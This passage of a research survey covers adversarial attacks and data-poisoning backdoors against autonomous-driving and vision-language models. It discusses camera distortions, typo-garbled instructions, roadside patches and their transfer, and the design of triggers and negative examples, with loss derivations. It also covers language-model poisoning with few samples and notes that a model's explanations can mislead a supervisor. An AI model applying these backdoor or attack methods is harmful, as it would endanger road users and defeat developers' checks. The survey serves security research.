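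Sahu and colleagues simulated three kinds of attack. In the first, called Poltergeist, sound waves disturb the motion sensors in a camera's image stabiliser. The stabiliser then corrects for movement that is not happening and blurs the picture. In the second, electromagnetic signals interfere with the camera's circuits and produce coloured strips across the image. The third adds small pixel changes that make object detectors report "ghost" objects. The team applied all three effects to CARLA's images in software, without attacking a real camera. An attacker would need write access to the camera feed to carry out the ghost-object attack.

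CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for running a red light. An agent that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

TransFuser's score fell from 100 without an attack to 0.13 with every frame blurred. The agent still covered 65% of the route, so it must have committed many infractions. It scored 18 with one frame in four blurred, and 36 with one frame in eleven blurred, or about twice per second. InterFuser's score fell from 74.24 to 1.47 with every frame blurred, but only to 70 with one frame in eleven blurred. Sahu and colleagues attribute its smaller drops in score to the safety rules it applies to its control commands. These rules also made it drive so slowly on clean images that it ran out of time, which explains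 its low starting score.

A driving score near zero does not by itself show how dangerously a car behaved. Under the strongest continuous electromagnetic interference, TransFuser scored 0.26 with no penalised infractions, because it got stuck after completing 0.26% of a 1,130-metre route, or about three metres. Stopping almost at once is a nuisance and sometimes a hazard. A car that drives on for hundreds of metres and keeps hitting things can also score near zero, but it is far more dangerous.

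The weaker attacks gave erratic results. With medium interference, TransFuser scored a perfect 100 when the attack affected one frame in four, but only 21.6 when it affected one in eleven. Under the milder version of the ghost-object attack, it scored 23.4 with every frame altered and 1.13 with one in four altered. InterFuser reached 100 in three of the nine interference conditions, well above its score on clean images. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether a distortion happens to cover something important.

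Chance is also a likely explanation. All the tests used one route, and many of the scores are exactly what a single run with one or two infractions would produce. For example, one collision with another vehicle lowers a perfect score from 100 to 60. There is strong evidence that continuous heavy blur ruins both agents' driving, because their scores fell sharply and the cars strayed far from the lane centre, by an average of 5.13 metres for InterFuser. The evidence is too limited to rank the weaker attacks or to determine how many affected frames are needed to cause a crash. Heavy blur is also easy to see in the camera images, and *AD²* includes a detector for such frames.

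### Changing what an image contains without visible noise

An attacker can also hide a change by altering the image with a generative model, a network that produces synthetic images, instead of adding a bounded amount of noise. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that compresses a camera image into the generative model's internal code, alters that code slightly, and produces a new image from it. The attack searches for an image that still resembles the original but gives very different features inside the driving model, especially for the road surface and the parts of the scene the driving model attends to most.

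The tests used recorded CARLA scenes and two driving models, TransFuser and SimLingo, the latter a vision-language-action model. An attack counted as successful if the planned path led to a collision, left the road or strayed too far from the lane. In open-loop tests, the attack succeeded in 88.24% of ordinary highway scenes for TransFuser, and in 87.14% of daytime and 85.98% of night-time scenes for SimLingo. PerC-AL, a competing method, had a higher success rate against TransFuser, at 97.06%, but visibly degraded the images.

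Zeng and colleagues call this a grey-box attack because the attacker needs only part of the model. To compute the altered image, the attacker needs gradients from the target's own Transformer, a widely used type of neural network, which in practice means having its parameters. Developers often start from public vision models, so an attacker may already have a close copy of that part. Zeng and colleagues also write that the method comes close to a black-box attack, since the attacker only has to know that the target contains a Transformer, but this is enough only when an image computed on one model also works on another.

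Each altered image took about 6.7 seconds to produce. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers more than 90 metres in that time, so an attacker could not use the method in this form to respond to each new frame.

### Typing errors in the text that Alpamayo reads

Models that accept text can make mistakes even when the images are untouched. Teymoorianfard and colleagues tested this on NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, both older than the current flagship. They changed capitalization, scrambled words and altered individual characters in the short instruction that accompanies the video. The attacker could not add new commands, and the changes were meant to preserve the instruction's meaning. Speech recognition and other text-processing software can garble instructions in a similar way, so the results also bear on reliability when there is no attacker.

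The first tests were open-loop and used 195 scenes from NVIDIA's driving dataset. For each scene, the attacker could try up to 100 garbled versions of the instruction and needed only one to work. A language model compared the object mentioned in the reasoning, its relation to the car, the risk it posed and the planned action before and after the attack. Depending on which of these the attacker wanted to change, 76% to 89% of attacks on Alpamayo 1 succeeded, and 43% to 63% on Alpamayo 1.5. The planned path was harder to disturb. The attack added more than a metre to the path's average error in 33.6% of scenes for Alpamayo 1 and 11.5% for Alpamayo 1.5.

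The second set of tests was closed-loop and used 50 clips in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's driving simulator. The model received one randomly garbled instruction at each step. With Alpamayo 1, the car's path changed in 72% of clips and the reasoning changed in 48% to 62%. With Alpamayo 1.5, the path changed in 48% and the reasoning in 40% to 44%. The paper's abstract lists the 89% for reasoning beside the closed-loop 72% for paths, but the 89% comes from the open-loop tests, which allowed up to 100 tries.

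The 72% figure depends heavily on the threshold. A clip counted toward it if, for at least four steps in a row, the car was more than half a metre further from the recorded car's position than in a clean run. A car can meet that condition just by driving slightly slower. With a threshold of three metres, the rates fell to 32% for Alpamayo 1 and 20% for Alpamayo 1.5.

Chance may also explain some of the results, as with the random patch. Teymoorianfard and colleagues subtract the deviation in a clean run to avoid counting normal drift as an effect of the attack. But they note that clean runs in the simulator vary, and subtracting one run does not remove the variation between runs. Comparing two clean runs in the same way would show how often the threshold is crossed without an attack. The crash figures are smaller and easier to interpret. Among the 50 clips, successful attacks on Alpamayo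 1 added about three or four collisions.

Changes in the reasoning and changes in the path were only weakly related. Some garbled instructions changed the explanation but barely affected the path, while others changed the path and left the explanation almost intact. In the open-loop tests on Alpamayo 1, scenes in which the attack changed the stated object, risk or plan had slightly fewer collisions than the same scenes with clean text. Where the attack changed the path, the collision rate rose from 9.75% to 15.56%. For Alpamayo 1.5, it rose from zero to 10.68%, but in only about 22 scenes. Someone supervising such a model by reading its explanations could therefore miss a bad path, because the explanation may still be sensible.

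The content of the instruction mattered little. Correctly spelled instructions with a harmful intent had little effect on Alpamayo 1, and the average path error even fell slightly, from 0.93 metres to between 0.84 and 0.88. Garbling a harmful instruction worked about as well as garbling a neutral one. Length mattered much more. In the open-loop tests, path attacks succeeded in 15.4% of scenes with a 12-token instruction (a token is a word or part of a word), 33.6% with the standard 29 tokens and 53.0% with 51. Alpamayo 1.5 also accepts navigation commands, and garbling those changed the path in 12.4% of scenes, about the same as garbling the main instruction.

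Some garbled instructions changed the length of the reasoning instead of its content. In 24.8% of open-loop scenes, the attacker could make Alpamayo 1 write at least twice as much as usual. The model's running time grows in proportion to the number of tokens it writes, so longer reasoning delays the planned path. Very occasionally the model wrote no reasoning, but never in the closed-loop tests.

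### A camouflaged car and a model that answers in words

An attacker who cannot alter the text or the camera feed can still change the scene. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Kong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a computed texture that covers the whole body of a car, so that some of it is visible from any side. The main target was Dolphins, a vision-language model adapted for driving, which answers questions about a scene in text.

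The method adjusts a car's texture to make the model's internal features for that car as different as possible from those for the same car with its normal texture. The same texture can work with many different questions because the method does not try to produce any particular answer. The attacker must have a copy of the model to obtain its internal features. The experiments used images rendered with CARLA, not physical cars.

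The texture led to wrong answers about what the car should do in 78% of cases, about what would happen next in 56%, and about what was in the scene in 28%. The average was 54%, compared with 24% for the best earlier camouflage method. A random texture scored 0% on all three, so on this measure the effect came from the computed pattern and not from unusual paint alone.

The random texture did affect another measure, in which a language model rated how well the answers matched those for the normal car, with 10 as a perfect match. The random texture scored 8.2 and the computed one 4.3. An unusual car was enough to change the wording, but only the computed texture often changed the decision. The study measured Dolphins' text answers about driving, though, and a wrong recommendation becomes dangerous only if another part of the system acts on it.

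### Attacks that work on a model the attacker has never seen

The attacks by Bouzidi and colleagues and by Kong and colleagues need white-box access to a model, and the method by Zeng and colleagues needs it for one component. Teymoorianfard and colleagues only needed to query the model, and the distortions in *AD²* did not require even that. White-box access is easy to get for a published research model, but carmakers don't usually release the models in their cars. The practical question is whether an attack computed on one model also works on another, which researchers call transfer.

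Small pixel changes transferred poorly between planners. Bouzidi and colleagues computed a fixed pattern on each of their four planners and applied it to the other three. The patterns had almost no effect when transferred between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners. DiffusionDrive uses a different image encoder and shrinks the image to a quarter as many pixels, which changes a faint pattern before it reaches the network. Transfer within the GTRS family had a modest effect. A pattern computed on GTRS-DP cut that planner's own driving score from 0.87 to 0.09. On GTRS-Dense, the same pattern was 100% successful by the study's definition, although it cut the driving score only from 0.86 to 0.78 and raised the collision rate from 6.33% to 10.13%.

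Roadside patches seem to transfer far better between driving models that answer in words. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) tested three such models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. In the CARLA simulator, they placed patches on a bus shelter beside a pedestrian crossing and on a motorway billboard. The patch at the crossing was meant to make the model recommend keeping speed or accelerating towards a pedestrian, and the one on the motorway was meant to make it recommend turning towards a concrete barrier. The team computed the patches by querying the models and observing their answers, so the attack is black-box throughout.

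Patches retained between 73% and 91% of their success rate when used on models other than the one they were computed for. For example, a hypothetical patch that worked in 80% of trials on its own model and 64% on another would have a transfer rate of 80%. In individual frames from the period when the car had to decide what to do, patches produced the intended recommendation 78.5% to 89.1% of the time on their own model and 64.7% to 79.4% on others. A safety mechanism that ignores errors lasting only a frame or two would therefore not be enough.

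Fernandez and colleagues attribute much of the patches' transfer between models to shared image encoders. Dolphins and LeapVAD both use encoders from the CLIP family, which learn from matched images and captions, and patches transferred especially well between them. OmniDrive's different encoder gave it almost no protection, although Fernandez and colleagues describe the model as partly isolated by it. OmniDrive's score for vulnerability to other models' patches was 0.81, compared with 0.82 for Dolphins.

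Shared components probably explain some of the contrast with DERAIL, since transfer there also appeared only between planners with the same encoder. The kind of attack matters too, because a large, visible pattern is more likely than faint noise to survive resizing and processing by a different network. The two studies also measure different outputs, a planned path in one and a recommendation in words in the other. The high transfer rates for roadside patches are a reason to test planners with visible patches computed on other models, but they do not show that those planners would fail.

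In *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026) altered recorded driving videos using LanguageBind, a public video model, as a stand-in for the target. One stage changes objects in selected frames. The next focuses on areas that move between frames, to disrupt how the model interprets changes in the scene. The attacker needs no access to the target model but must be able to alter its video input.

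With both stages, the attack succeeded on 71% of BDD100K videos for Video-LLaVA, 84.2% for Qwen2.5-VL and 46.2% for Dolphins. On nuScenes, the rates were 83%, 96.5% and 47.1%. The second stage raised the success rate substantially for the two general-purpose models. On nuScenes, the first stage alone succeeded in 57.6% of cases for Video-LLaVA and 64.7% for Qwen2.5-VL. Dolphins, the only one of the three adapted for driving, was the least affected.

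An attack counts as successful here if the model's description of the video shares too few words with its original description. The paper gives "slow down" and "reduce speed" as two ways of expressing the same instruction, but they have no words in common. This measure can therefore count a harmless rewording as a successful attack and a change from "the light is red" to "the light is green" as a failed one.

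## How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

An attacker who can alter training data chooses a trigger and a target action, then alters some examples so that the two appear together. The developer unknowingly trains the harmful behaviour into the model, so the attacker does not have to look for a weakness in the finished model.

For example, the trigger might be an unusual logo on the back of a van, and the target action might be hard braking. In most recordings, drivers follow vans at a steady distance. In the altered ones, the van carries the logo and the recorded action is hard braking. A model can match both kinds of recording only if it responds to the logo, so training strengthens that response, just as it strengthens the response to brake lights. The training procedure does not distinguish a backdoor from a legitimate rare rule, such as stopping for a school bus.

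### The training loss in two parts

Imitation learning adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss, which is the average error between the policy's output and the recorded action. If an attacker has altered a share $p$ of the examples, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = (1-p)\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta(s),\,a)\big]}_{L_{\text{clean}}} \;+\; p\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta(s+\delta),\,a^*)\big]}_{L_{\text{poison}}}$$

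Here $\ell$ is the error on one example, $a$ is the recorded action, $s+\delta$ is a scene with the trigger added, and $a^*$ is the target action. The share $p$ is the poisoning rate. The developer's code averages the error over all the examples without separating these two parts.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write their loss as the same sum in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* puts an adjustable weight on the poisoned part, but only someone who runs the training can set that weight directly. An attacker who can only change the training data has to increase the poisoned part's influence by altering more examples.

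The attacker does not need rewards to plant a backdoor. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, 2025) describes how simple edits to the dataset can plant backdoors in policies that learn only from demonstrations.

### Why clean test scores barely move

A test set without the trigger measures only $L_{\text{clean}}$. A model that can tell triggered scenes from ordinary ones can achieve a low value on both parts of the loss at once, and its test results will look normal.

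The two-part loss also limits how much damage the backdoor can do to normal driving. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters that minimise the clean part alone, and $\theta^*$ the parameters that minimise the whole loss. Since $\theta^*$ does at least as well as $\theta_0$ on the whole loss, rearranging the two sums gives

$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta^*) - L_{\text{clean}}(\theta_0) \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\big[L_{\text{poison}}(\theta_0) - L_{\text{poison}}(\theta^*)\big]$$

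The bracketed term is how much better the backdoored model is than the clean one at producing the target action. The error on clean examples can rise by at most a fraction of that improvement, about 0.05 at a 5% poisoning rate and 0.11 at 10%. This limit applies to training error and assumes that training finds the minimum. It can be loose because a clean policy's error on the target action is usually large.

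In experiments, poisoned models have mostly performed about as well as clean ones when the trigger is absent. In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) poisoned 10% of a lane-keeping dataset from the CARLA simulator, and the agents' average total reward without the trigger fell by only 0.7%. Shuai and colleagues found that the planner's path error on clean recordings was slightly lower with a poisoned world model than with a clean one.

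But backdoors aren't always stealthy. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested backdoors in vision-language-action models that control robot arms in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026). With only 1% of the demonstrations poisoned, two earlier attack methods lowered the success rate on normal tasks by about nine percentage points on average, and in the worst case from 94.5% to 58.2%. The baseline success rates came from other publications, so differences in test procedure may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of one that large. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on general vision-language models, also found that clean performance varied considerably between triggers.

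A developer may overlook even a real drop in the model's score. Researchers can train an otherwise identical model on clean data and compare the two, but a developer who does not suspect poisoning has only the poisoned model and no reason to think it should have scored higher.

### What changes when the data contains rewards

In offline reinforcement learning, each record also holds a reward. Many of these algorithms estimate a value $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$:

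$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the state that followed. The policy then favours the action with the highest value, so an attacker has to make the target action look valuable whenever the trigger is present.

Gong and colleagues point out that lowering the reward for good driving in triggered scenes would not achieve this. If keeping speed behind the van with the logo earned a very low reward, the policy would avoid it, but it might slow gently or change lanes rather than brake hard, because no record gives hard braking a high reward. The dataset may not contain a truly bad action to promote, since it usually comes from reasonable driving.

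Gong and colleagues therefore trained a second policy on the same dataset to minimise the total reward, and used it to find a harmful action for each state. They changed a record $(s, a, r)$ to $(s+\delta,\, a_w,\, r_h)$, where $a_w$ is the harmful action and $r_h$ is a reward high enough to mislead the algorithm but not so high as to stand out. Their stated objective has the same two parts as the imitation loss, in that the poisoned policy should stay close to a normal policy on ordinary states and close to the harmful policy on triggered states.

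In the CARLA task, the policies received small camera images, and the trigger was a white patch that software added to one corner of each affected image. Across nine algorithms, showing the patch for 20 consecutive time steps lowered the total reward by an average of 47.4%, on a scale from the worst agent to the best clean one. Showing it for one step in every ten lowered the reward by 20.1%. The study did not count crashes separately, so part of the loss may be slow or untidy driving. An attacker also couldn't reproduce this fixed patch with a roadside sign, because the sign's position in the image would change as the car approached.

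A later attack, *CS-GBA* (2026), also gives its poisoned records a high reward, but it selects which records to alter instead of choosing them at random, and it poisons only 5% of the data. Changing the reward has no effect on an algorithm that only copies recorded actions, so an attack on such an algorithm depends entirely on the altered state and action.

The fixed dataset also helps the attacker. An agent that learned by driving in a simulator could encounter the trigger, brake hard and receive a real penalty, which would correct the inflated value.

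### Negative examples

A model that has learned to brake for a van with a certain logo may also brake for vans with similar logos. Such false activations could expose the backdoor before the attacker uses it. To prevent them, the attacker can add negative examples, which pair something close to the trigger with correct behaviour. They add a third part to the loss:

$$L(\theta) = (1-p-q)\,L_{\text{clean}} + p\,L_{\text{poison}} + q\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta(s+\delta'),\,a)\big]$$

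Here $\delta'$ is a near-trigger, $a$ is the normal action and $q$ is the share of negative examples. A model can now keep the loss low only by responding to the differences between $\delta$ and $\delta'$.

Chen and colleagues trained their MetaDrive policies with and without negative examples. One of their triggers was two cars passing the ego vehicle at the same time. Without negative examples, the policy failed every drive that included a similar but incomplete manoeuvre, such as a single car passing. With them, it failed 0% of these drives on easy maps, 9% on medium ones and 11% on hard ones. A clean policy failed 23% of the time on medium maps and 18% on hard ones, so the remaining failures look like ordinary driving errors. Reward on normal drives did not fall.

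Adding negative examples makes more work for the attacker. Chen and colleagues used as many negative examples as poisoned ones, so if their 10% poisoning rate counts only the poisoned ones, the attacker supplied nearly twice as much data as the rate indicates.

Without negative examples in the training data, objects that resemble the trigger can also activate the backdoor. In the vanishing-rider attack by Shuai and colleagues, the trigger was a delivery rider in yellow. At a 5% poisoning rate, the attack took effect in 86.2% of samples with that rider, but also in 24.6% of samples with a rider in blue and 31.4% with a yellow bicycle. Some of the failures with the blue rider and yellow bicycle were probably ordinary errors, since the clean model made them too.

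Negative examples can also make a backdoor depend on two triggers at once. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, November 2026) showed this in models that control robot arms, not vehicles. One version of the attack required both a slight shift in the arm's reported starting position and a faint pattern in the camera image. The researchers altered 20% of the demonstrations and included frames in which only one trigger appeared and the robot's action was correct.

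On 100 recorded frames from a cube-sorting task, the model predicted the target action 79% of the time when both triggers were present and never when the trigger was incomplete. On 100 frames from a pick-and-place task, the rates were 43% with both triggers and 46% with an incomplete one, so the model had not learned to require both. Negative examples evidently don't guarantee that a backdoor will respond only to the complete trigger.

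Other versions in the same study used words in the instruction to switch the backdoor on or off. The attack succeeded in 63% to 71% of cases with the activating word and in none with the suppressing word, even though the physical trigger was still present. A tester who had guessed the physical trigger correctly could therefore still see normal behaviour.

### Graffiti and a change of language

*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (April 2026) also combines two triggers, this time in a driving model. One is graffiti that an image generator paints onto building walls in the camera pictures. The other is a change in the question's language, for example from English to Chinese. When both are present, the model is supposed to add text the attacker chose to an otherwise plausible answer.

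The model, DriveVLM, answers questions about driving scenes but does not control a car. For this model, the paper cites a lightweight question-answering model by Gopalkrishnan, Greer and Trivedi, in versions with 235 million and 769 million parameters. The tests used six camera views per scene from nuScenes, with questions and answers from the companion dataset DriveLM.

According to the abstract, a 10% poisoning rate gave a 90% attack success rate and no false activations. The detailed results differ slightly:

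| Poisoning rate | Success, smaller model | Success, larger model | False activations, smaller | False activations, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 75% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 85% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 0.56% | 0% |

The 90% figure is the larger model's average over the three rates. Every success rate in the paper's main comparison is a multiple of five, which suggests that each test had only about 20 triggered cases. If so, 75% means 15 out of 20, and the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 51% to 91%. The 0.56% is probably one false activation among 180 clean cases.

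The translation seems to account for most of the attack's success. In versions of the larger model trained with only one kind of trigger, translation succeeded in 95% of cases on average and graffiti in 11.7%. Translation alone was also more successful than the two triggers together. The false-activation rate covers only clean inputs, so it does not show whether the two-trigger model would also respond to a translated question without graffiti. If it did, the attack would depend on access to the text the model receives, and painting graffiti on a wall would add little.

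On clean questions, the smaller model's BLEU-1 score, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, rose from 62.0 to 65.5 at the 10% poisoning rate. The paper attributes this rise to the triggers acting like extra variety in the training data, which makes the model more robust. However, ROUGE-L and CIDEr, two other measures of similarity to the reference, fell for both sizes of model. Three older backdoor methods also raised BLEU-1 at this rate, although the paper argues that their triggers disrupt the model. Ordinary variation between training runs would explain this mixed pattern at least as well. A tester looking for a backdoor by watching for a fall in BLEU-1 would have seen a rise instead.

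### Reflections that make a model slow to answer

A backdoor can slow a model's responses instead of triggering a manoeuvre. Liu and colleagues trained two vision-language models to give long, slow answers when a reflection appeared in the front camera image. They blended faint images of objects such as a bicycle, a bus or a person into DriveLM pictures to look like reflections in glass. In the training answers for these pictures, they put a long, irrelevant passage before the correct answer, either a funny story or a false notice that the model needed an update.

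An attack counted as successful if the model produced the irrelevant passage. At the standard 10% poisoning rate, success ranged from 0% to 45.8% for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL and from 13.4% to 42.9% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-Adapter, depending on the object and the passage. Success rose sharply with more poisoning. For LLaMA-Adapter with a bicycle reflection, it was 2.9% at a 5% rate, 62.7% at 15% and 70.9% at 20%. The results for the two passages are identical at each of these three rates, so the table probably reports one set of runs twice.

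With a motorbike reflection and the funny story, LLaMA-Adapter's average answer grew from 177 words to 229. Liu and colleagues did not measure the delay in seconds. A system that waited for even 177 words before every decision would be too slow for emergency braking, so the danger depends on whether a vehicle would use such a model for urgent decisions.

Reflections other than those used in training also activated the backdoor. A model trained on bicycle reflections often responded to motorbike reflections, and one trained with reflections in the front camera also responded to them in the rear camera. The attack used no negative examples, which are meant to prevent this kind of unintended activation.

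### How much data is 10%?

These studies commonly poison ten per cent of the training data, but it is hard to judge how much effort that takes without knowing the size of the dataset. In *State Backdoor* (2026), a study of robot arms with 100 recordings per dataset, ten per cent is ten recordings. In Gong and colleagues' driving dataset, it is 10,000 of the 100,000 time steps.

Planting a backdoor in a production-scale model could require a very large amount of poisoned data. A tenth of NVIDIA's training video for Alpamayo 2 Super would be about 11,500 hours. A single car recording eight hours a day would need almost four years to collect that much, and the trigger would have to appear throughout. Even 1% would be 1,150 hours. Someone with access to the files could edit existing recordings instead, but a change on that scale would be hard to hide from a developer who looked at the data.

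A 5% poisoning rate is more realistic for fine-tuning, where datasets are smaller. Shuai and colleagues reached that rate in a set of 28,130 short training records by editing 1,500 video frames, which a few people could do. The developer's method of selecting data also affects how many poisoned clips enter the training set. Searching fleet logs for rare events such as hard braking could pull in a disproportionate number, while discarding clips of braking without a visible cause would remove them.

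Several attacks also work below 10%, though with uneven results:

| Study | Model and inputs | Poisoning rate | Success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuai and colleagues | World model and planner, front-camera video | 2.5% | 70.0% |
| *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* | Driving question-answering, six cameras and text | 2.5% | 75% |
| Liu and colleagues | LLaMA-Adapter, six cameras and text | 5% | 0.7% to 2.9% |
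| *BackdoorVLM* | LLaVA-1.5, general images and text | About 5% | Consistently high; the same triggers were weak at 1% |
| Huang and colleagues | Physical robot arm, camera and text | About 1% | 57.5% |

Huang and colleagues used only two poisoned demonstrations alongside 200 clean ones for each of four tasks, but they also controlled the training. They computed the trigger's appearance from the model's parameters and kept the updates from clean and poisoned data separate. In simulation, this method completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of trials on average.

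Two earlier methods that mixed the data in the ordinary way reached only 8% to 18%, depending on the model, although they made the robot fail its own task in 70% to 94% of triggered trials. At a 1% poisoning rate, ordinary poisoning therefore often disrupted a robot but rarely steered it through a series of steps. Sudden braking is a much simpler target than picking up a cup and placing it on a plate, so a low poisoning rate might be enough to cause it.

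### Does the percentage matter, or the number?

For language models, the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a trigger phrase that made them write gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

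The same pattern appeared in experiments that fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

If driving models behaved this way, a larger dataset would not protect them. As a rough comparison, 250 clips of 20 seconds each total 1.4 hours of video, about 0.0012% of what NVIDIA used for Alpamayo 2 Super.

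None of the driving studies described here tests whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their percentage of the dataset. Those that try several poisoning rates use a dataset of fixed size, so the number and percentage rise together, and the results fit either explanation. A direct test would be to plant the same number of poisoned clips in driving datasets of very different sizes and compare the success rates.

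Either the number of poisoned examples or their fraction $p$ could matter more. Adding clean data lowers $p$, but the model still sees every poisoned example once per pass through the data, with more clean examples in between. The number should therefore matter more if those clean examples do not undo what the model learned from the poisoned ones, which is plausible for a strange phrase that appears nowhere else in the training text.

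In driving, whether more clean data weakens a backdoor may depend on the trigger. An odd symbol on a van would be about as rare as a strange phrase in text. Riders and passing cars, however, are everywhere in fleet recordings, nearly always with a correct response, so a larger dataset would supply more natural negative examples and might weaken the backdoor. Huang and colleagues measured such a conflict between clean and poisoned data in one of their robot models, where the updates from the two conflicted 68% of the time under ordinary mixed training.

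Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours and left open whether more complex ones need more poisoned data as models grow. Braking at the sight of a symbol is close to what they tested, but steering into another lane at a particular moment, in response to how several cars move, is much further from it.

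## Backdoors triggered by the movements of other vehicles

A backdoor can respond to how nearby cars move instead of to a printed or painted pattern. One or more drivers perform the trigger in ordinary cars and then drive away, leaving no object for a road crew to remove or an investigator to find.

The movements of a nearby car can also reach the model through any sensor the vehicle uses to locate other vehicles, whether camera, radar or lidar. A patch or sticker works only through a camera, and its appearance changes with distance, angle and light, which is why Chen and colleagues consider such triggers hard to use on the road. A developer can't filter out the positions of nearby cars, because no car can drive safely without that information.

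Some triggers depend on both movement and appearance. Shuai and colleagues added their delivery rider to training clips and made the rider shift and grow from frame to frame, as an oncoming rider would. A rider in blue activated the backdoor far less often than one in yellow. If a trigger consists only of movement, the attacker can use a car of any colour.

### False forecasts of where other cars will go

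Researchers first studied several of these triggers in the prediction software of a modular stack. In *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023), Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues from the Swiss university EPFL and the car-parts supplier Valeo planted backdoors in an open model called Autobot. The model predicts a vehicle's path from a map and about two seconds of past movement.

Their scenario involves three vehicles. The ego vehicle runs a model that predicts the path of a second vehicle, and the attacker drives the third. When the attacker performs the trigger, the model predicts that the second vehicle is about to brake or turn, although that vehicle is driving normally. The ego vehicle may then plan around a manoeuvre that never happens.

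Messaoud and colleagues altered some of the scenes in nuScenes, including the recorded future paths, and compared four types of trigger. A spatial trigger is a car at a certain position, and a temporal trigger is a manoeuvre over time, such as braking. A behavioural trigger is a car that copies another car's movements exactly. A composite trigger combines position with a manoeuvre. The table shows the average distance between the predicted path and the false path the attacker wanted, so a lower number means the model learned the backdoor better. The clean model's average error on ordinary scenes was 3.5 metres.

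| Trigger | 10% of scenes poisoned | 30% poisoned | Error on ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at a set position ahead | 5.6 m | About 3.4 m | Up to 3.9 m |
| Car at a set position behind | 5.9 m | About 3.4 m | Up to 3.9 m |
| Braking car | 6.4 m | 4.1 m | 5.2 m at 30% |
| Car that slows, speeds up and slows again | Not reported | 2.9 m | 3.8 m at 30% |
| Two cars moving in unison | 2.9 m | 2.4 m | Within 5 cm of the clean model at 10% |

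Of the triggers in the table, the model learned the synchronous movement of two cars best, and its ordinary predictions barely got worse. Messaoud and colleagues suggest that the position triggers did worse because the recordings already contained many cars in those positions, with nobody braking in response. Those scenes acted as negative examples. Two cars rarely move in perfect unison, so little in the clean data contradicted the link between that trigger and braking.

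The synchronous trigger requires the attacker to control two cars, so the team focused on a composite trigger, which worked about as well and needs only one driver. Poisoning 5% of scenes was enough for the model to predict the false path about as accurately as it predicted ordinary driving. When the trigger appeared, the average distance between the predicted path and the vehicle's true path rose from 3.5 to 6.7 metres if the target was braking, and to 4.6 metres if it was a curve.

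The attacker's car could even be behind the vehicle whose path the model was predicting. Drivers have little reason to brake because the car behind them has braked, so the model had learned a correlation that does not reflect how people drive. An engineer who looked for the cause of a bad prediction only in the traffic ahead would miss it.

The usual accuracy measures may also miss such a backdoor. Many predictors return several possible paths, and these measures score only the path closest to the one the vehicle actually took. A backdoor that corrupted the other paths could leave the score unchanged, while a cautious planner might still react to them. Messaoud and colleagues left this possibility for later work. They also measured only predictions, so the study doesn't show how often an ego vehicle would brake or crash.

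*Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, also from 2023, hides the poisoned examples better. A recorded path that suddenly leaves its lane would look wrong to a reviewer, so the attack also bends the lanes in the poisoned scene until the false path appears to follow the road. The attacker needs the training data but no knowledge of the victim's model. On the Argoverse dataset, with 5% of the examples poisoned, the trigger added more than a metre to the average error of the HiVT predictor in 91% of cases. Without the trigger, the error grew by less than half a metre in 95% of cases.

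### A learned controller that drives into the car ahead

A wrong prediction is dangerous only if the planner acts on it. An earlier attack did not rely on a planner, because it targeted a model that sets the car's acceleration directly. *Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) used the SUMO traffic simulator to put one automated car among human-driven ones on circular roads. The car had been trained with reinforcement learning to smooth out the waves of braking that form in dense traffic.

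The trigger was a particular combination of the positions and speeds of nearby cars, which one malicious driver could bring about. In one version, the automated car then braked and accelerated in a way that created a traffic jam. The waves of braking travel away from the attacker, which makes their source hard to trace. In the other version, the automated car accelerated into the attacker's car so the attacker could claim insurance. Once this starts, the gap between the cars only shrinks, so the trigger condition holds until they collide.

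Without the trigger, the model's total reward fell by at most 1%. The attack assumes more access than data poisoning usually does, because the attacker retrains the model and supplies it to the user. The crash version also puts the attacker's own car in the collision.

### Describing a manoeuvre in temporal logic

Chen and colleagues extended movement triggers to driving policies trained by offline reinforcement learning. The coordinated movement of two cars triggers their attack, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Working out every position of both cars by hand would be slow, and small differences in timing would spoil the pattern, so they described each manoeuvre in temporal logic and had a program search for movements that fit.

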